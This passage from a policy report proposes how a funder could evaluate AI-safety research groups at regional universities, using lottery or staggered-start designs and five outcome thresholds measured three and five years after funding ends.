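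A lottery for AI safety groups would also be small. Suppose 20 near-equal groups enter a draw for ten awards, and two of the ten losers are still working five years after the awards end. The difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only if at least eight of the ten winners were still working too. A draw this small could therefore detect only a very large effect, unless several countries ran the same trial and pooled their results.

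Staggered starts are easier to defend politically because every group that qualifies eventually gets the money. The funder picks all the groups at once and draws lots for which ones start now and which start in three years. Until then, the waiting groups show what would have happened without an award. GAO made a similar comparison between EPSCoR states and states that had not yet joined, but the order of joining was not random. Staggered starts can test early steps, such as hiring and proposals to open programmes, but not whether groups survive after the award, because by then every group has had one. The waiting groups may also put off looking for other money.

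Under any design, the funder should track individuals by name. NSF's EPSCoR data are self-reported totals for active projects, and the National Academies committee complained that published data were too aggregated to evaluate the programme. Meek and Nisar recommend a common data repository that follows the same measures over time. A safety programme could go further by asking every applicant, including those it rejects, for permission to look up their jobs, grants and papers for 15 years. That would show whether people who leave the region take their work with them, and whether rejected applicants do as well as funded ones. The $20,000 a year in the example budget would pay part of one analyst's salary, and that analyst could cover several groups.

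NSF could try some of this within EPSCoR. The law directs that EPSCoR "should maintain its experimental component" through innovative methods. NSF's FY 2027 budget request also includes a Metascience Unit to explore new ways of reviewing proposals and awarding grants.

### Five outcomes to record

The funder should publish its thresholds before the first award, so that nobody can choose them to fit the results. These are suggested thresholds for the five-person group, three and five years after the money ends.

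| Outcome | Three years after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | At least four of the five filled, all on the university's permanent budget | At least three |
| Open money | At least two live grants from funders that reserve nothing for the region | The same, from at least two different funders |
| Leadership | Someone other than the founder leads an open grant | A successor runs the group, or two people besides the founder lead open grants |
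| Trained people | At least 40 percent of former students and staff work in the region | The same |
| Safety work | At least half of papers and tools are about AI safety, and two of the best five pass a blind reading | The same |

The threshold for posts allows for some shrinkage, since nearly half of the surviving Engineering Research Centers had fewer faculty than before. Co-funded grants don't count as open money. The 40 percent threshold for trained people is modest because more than half of Americans with doctorates work outside the state where they earned them.

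Continued work on safety is the hardest threshold to measure and the easiest to stop meeting. A group can change subjects and still meet all the others. NSF's eight EPSCoR collaborations for FY 2026 suggest which subjects local funders might favor. Six use AI in work on subjects such as stronger crops, rare minerals and contaminants in food, but none studies the safety of AI itself. Such work may be good science that the state needs, but it isn't what a safety funder means to pay for.

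In the blind reading, outside experts would judge the group's five best papers or tools with the names removed, mixed with work by established safety groups and by the applicants who lost the draw. A piece passes if the experts place it in the top half. Some experts will recognise the authors. Tools need a different check, such as whether anyone outside the group uses them. Citation counts would cost less, but they are slow to accumulate and favour popular topics. The funder should also write down at the start what it counts as AI safety, since the broadest definitions include cars and factory machines.

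The results should cover every group that started, including those the funder dropped in year four. A reasonable target is for half of them to meet at least four of the five thresholds, including the one for safety work. Groups that lost the lottery need the same checks on the same dates. An award that began in 2028 would end in 2035, and the last check would come in 2040. Long before then, the funder can see whether the university had added the posts to its budget by year four and whether the group was applying to open programmes.
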